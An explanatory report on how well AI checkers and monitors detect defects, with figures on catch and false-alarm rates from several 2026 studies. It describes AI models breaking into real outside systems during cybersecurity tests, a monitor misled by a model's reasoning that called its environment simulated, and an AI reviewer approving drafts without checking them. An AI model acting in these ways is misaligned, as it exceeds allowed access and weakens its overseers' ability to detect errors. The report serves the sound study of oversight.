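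An AI checker can make up for a poor catch rate by reading every output. In the earlier spot-check example, 50 of a week's 10,000 outputs were still defective after the overseer had finished. Suppose an AI checker reads all 10,000, catches 25% of the defective ones and wrongly flags 3% of the sound ones. It flags about 311 outputs, of which 12 or 13 are defective. A person who examines the flagged outputs and recognises 60% of the real defects will remove seven or eight. The same person would find about one defect in 311 outputs chosen at random.

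### A hundred errors in ten papers

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers, then ran them through versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and through two commercial review tools. The models found the first set of errors too easily, so Litvak created subtler ones, some by deleting a passage.

The best system, a version of GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions. One deletion, for example, removed a paper's statements about pre-registration and about having reported every measure, and no system flagged the possibility that the researchers had left measures out.

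Litvak did not measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments, or about 51 per paper, to find seven of every ten planted errors. Some of the other comments may have been right, because the papers also had flaws that were not planted. The systems that caught more errors generally made more comments, which may explain part of their lead. An AI model also decided which comments matched a planted error, and Litvak checked only some of those decisions.

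### Facts missing from medical notes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested AI checkers on missing content and measured false alarms. They built 500 pairs of medical notes from consultation transcripts. Each pair had a sound note and a copy with either one fact removed or one thing added or altered. The checkers read the transcript with one note at a time.

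Eight versions of a standard checker scored the faulty note below the matching note without the error in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error added or altered content, counting ties as half. When the error removed a fact, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, where chance is 50%. Fox and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that an omission leaves no text in the note for the checker to compare with the transcript. The physicians in Biro's simulation caught missing content about as often as wrong content, so the gap may be specific to AI checkers.

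An organisation has no sound twin for comparison and has to decide whether to flag each note on its own.

| Checker | Notes with a missing fact that it flagged | Sound notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best standard checker that gives a score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Best standard checker that answers yes or no | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Lists the facts, then checks each in a separate step | 24.6% | 2.7% |
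| Lists and checks the facts within one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Rewording the instructions, asking eight times and having software optimise the prompt did not produce a usable checker. Listing the facts in the transcript first worked better, because the model could then check the note for each one, such as an antibiotic allergy, instead of being asked what was missing. With separate steps, each flag names the missing fact. A single prompt costs about five cents a note, a tenth as much as the separate steps, but returns only a score.

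Fox and colleagues built the test notes by listing facts from transcripts, which could favour a checker that does the same. But a fact-listing method with entirely different prompts separated faulty notes from sound ones about as well. A physician on the team also reviewed ten disputed notes without knowing which checker had given which verdict, and agreed with the fact-by-fact checker on all ten.

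Even the better methods missed most omissions, and their false alarm rates may be different on real notes. The single prompt's rule would have flagged about 44% of the real scribe notes in which a panel had confirmed no error, compared with 6.2% of the error-free test notes. An organisation therefore has to use its own notes to set the threshold for flagging.

### Evidence the checker can open

A checker can't find an error that leaves no trace in the material it reads. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, took correct records of AI agents' work in a simulated health-record system and made 416 faulty copies. Each copy had one error, such as the wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory check. Six AI checkers judged the originals and the copies. The middle columns of the table give the catch rate minus the false alarm rate, which is zero for a checker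 that flags faulty and correct work equally often.

| What the checkers saw | Errors that left the final answer unchanged | Errors that changed it | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the health record's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

With only the final answer, the checkers flagged more than half of the faulty records, but they flagged just as many correct ones.

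Even good checkers raise mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of records were faulty, only a quarter of the strongest checker's warnings would be correct. Medical training did not help. MedGemma, a version of Google's Gemma model tuned for medicine, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five checkers caught all nine.

Access to evidence also helps little if the checker doesn't look at it. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had a Claude model review AI-drafted financial briefs, each with nine figures from company filings. The model could look up one line of a filing at a time, and nine look-ups covered every line. Lijo varied the limit on look-ups and, at each limit, tested the model on 25 drafts with one wrong figure planted in each.

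| Look-ups allowed | Wrong figures caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

In another test, the reviewer could choose how much to check. Lijo gave it 40 drafts, 12 of which contained a wrong figure, and told it to count each look-up as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600. When told the true error rate of 30%, the reviewer caught all 12 errors. When told the rate was 3%, it made no look-ups on 29 of the 40 drafts, and nine wrong figures got through. Skipping the checks made sense given the times it had been told to use, because a full check takes 27 minutes, while leaving a draft unchecked at a 3% error rate loses 18 minutes on average.

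Telling the AI reviewer to treat the stated error rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing. It corrected the figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed the error. An organisation can log an AI reviewer's look-ups and treat any approval made without one as unchecked.

Lijo's reviewer made no corrections to 20 sound drafts, which is encouraging, but its false alarm rate could still be as high as 14%. The study also used a single reviewer model on a task where every figure had an exact source, so its 100% catch rate wouldn't carry over to omissions or matters of judgement.

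### Relying on the checked model's explanation

An AI agent's written reasoning can help a checker understand the agent's actions, but it can also lead the checker to excuse them. In Ghafouri's study, showing checkers the reasoning gave no overall benefit and lowered the score for misreported clinical values by 0.18. In a review of 40 cases where a checker had passed faulty work, the checker wrote in its explanation in nine of them that the reported value contradicted the health record.

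Anthropic found a similar problem when it reviewed incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The company later ran one of its AI monitors, built for reviewing records afterwards, on three of the incidents. The monitor would probably have missed one of them. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in that incident, because the model had repeatedly described its environment as simulated in its reasoning. When the reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

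Removing the reasoning would not always help. In another of the three incidents, the monitor probably raised a flag only because the model had noticed the harm and described it in its reasoning. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and examine anything that either run flags, though this would produce more false alarms.

*Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) measured this trade-off in a simulated supply chain. Six AI agents each handled one step and filed a report, and an AI auditor had to identify the step where a fault had entered. In one set of runs where none of the agents had named the right step, the auditor found it in 4.1% of cases when working from their reports and in 60.3% when working from the original documents.

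Arslan then deleted only the clause in which each agent named the step it suspected. The auditor's accuracy rose from 4.1% to 45.2% when no agent had named the right step, but fell from 70.5% to 55.7% when one had. In a second simulation, this one of software development, deleting the clause brought a similar gain with no detectable loss.

The auditor was also poor at rejecting the agents' false alarms. When an agent raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent party in 34% of cases when the agents ran on one model and 63% when they ran on another. It accused nobody in the 7,996 fault-free cases where no agent raised an alarm, so an organisation that tested such an auditor only on those cases would measure a false alarm rate of zero.

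### Checkers that fail together

A second checker adds little if it misses the same defects as the first. If each misses a share m of defects, and φ is the correlation between their misses, then

share missed by both = m² + φ × m × (1 − m)

For the earlier pair of checkers that each miss 20%, this gives 4% when φ is 0, about 10% when φ is 0.39 and 20% when φ is 1.

That is the average correlation Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found among the errors of nine models from seven developers' families. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli applied a formula from survey sampling, related to the earlier adjustment for clustered defects:

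effective number of judges = k / [1 + (k − 1) × φ]

For nine judges (k = 9), this gives 2.2, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6. A majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Choosing models from different developers hardly helped, and the most strongly correlated pair was a Claude model and a Gemini model.

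Kohli estimates that people's errors overlap less than the models' do, with ten annotators equivalent to four to six independent ones. However, Kohli treated the answer chosen by most of 100 people as correct, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. The task also did not involve searching for defects.

Combining checkers also helped little in Ghafouri's study, which did involve defects. The best single checker's catch rate was 0.81 higher than its false alarm rate, and combining all six raised the difference only to about 0.85.

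Litvak reached a more hopeful conclusion about combining systems, mainly because of a different counting method. A pooled review catches an error if any system mentions it, while a majority vote needs more than half of them to agree. Pooling can therefore raise the catch rate even when systems miss some of the same errors, but it also adds false alarms. Six checkers that each wrongly flag 5% of sound outputs would together flag about 26% of them if their false alarms were unrelated. Litvak's systems also missed some of the same errors. If the 11 systems had missed errors independently, together they would almost certainly have caught all 100, but all 11 missed the same seven.

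Combining different kinds of checker worked better. Ghafouri also wrote a program that applied fixed rules, such as requiring a laboratory result before certain orders. The program caught 71% of the errors, and a majority of the AI checkers caught 87%. Together they caught 97%, about as many as expected if their misses were independent. The program caught every skipped laboratory check but no wrong clinical codes, while the AI majority caught all the wrong codes. It is unknown how often the program raises false alarms, because Ghafouri had used it to select the correct records, so it could not wrongly flag any of them.

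### Sampling what the checker passed

Reviewing only the outputs that an AI checker flags can't reveal the defects it misses. In the example with 311 flags a week, 37 or 38 defects remain among the 9,689 outputs the checker passed.

To estimate how many defects the checker missed, people need to read a random sample of the outputs it passed, as lawyers do with documents that software has discarded. Suppose they read 300 passed outputs a week for ten weeks and find 12 defects. Scaled up to all the passed outputs, that is about 390 missed defects, compared with about 125 that the checker caught, so its catch rate is about 24% (95% confidence interval roughly 16% to 38%). If the readers miss some defects, the true catch rate is lower.

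The readers should work from source evidence such as the recording, the case file or the original filing. If they start from the AI checker's summary or the checked model's explanation, they are likely to miss what the checker missed.

Reviewing only the results of an AI search won't uncover what the search missed, as an Anthropic investigation shows. In July 2026, the company used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude might have had internet access during cybersecurity tests. The search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which staff came across in August while gathering transcripts for METR.

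The later search of 481 million transcripts found all four incidents again and no others as serious. Finding four out of four is compatible with a catch rate as low as 40%, and the search's designers already knew about those incidents. A random sample would help little with events this rare. A more practical test would be to plant altered copies of known incidents and see whether the search finds them.
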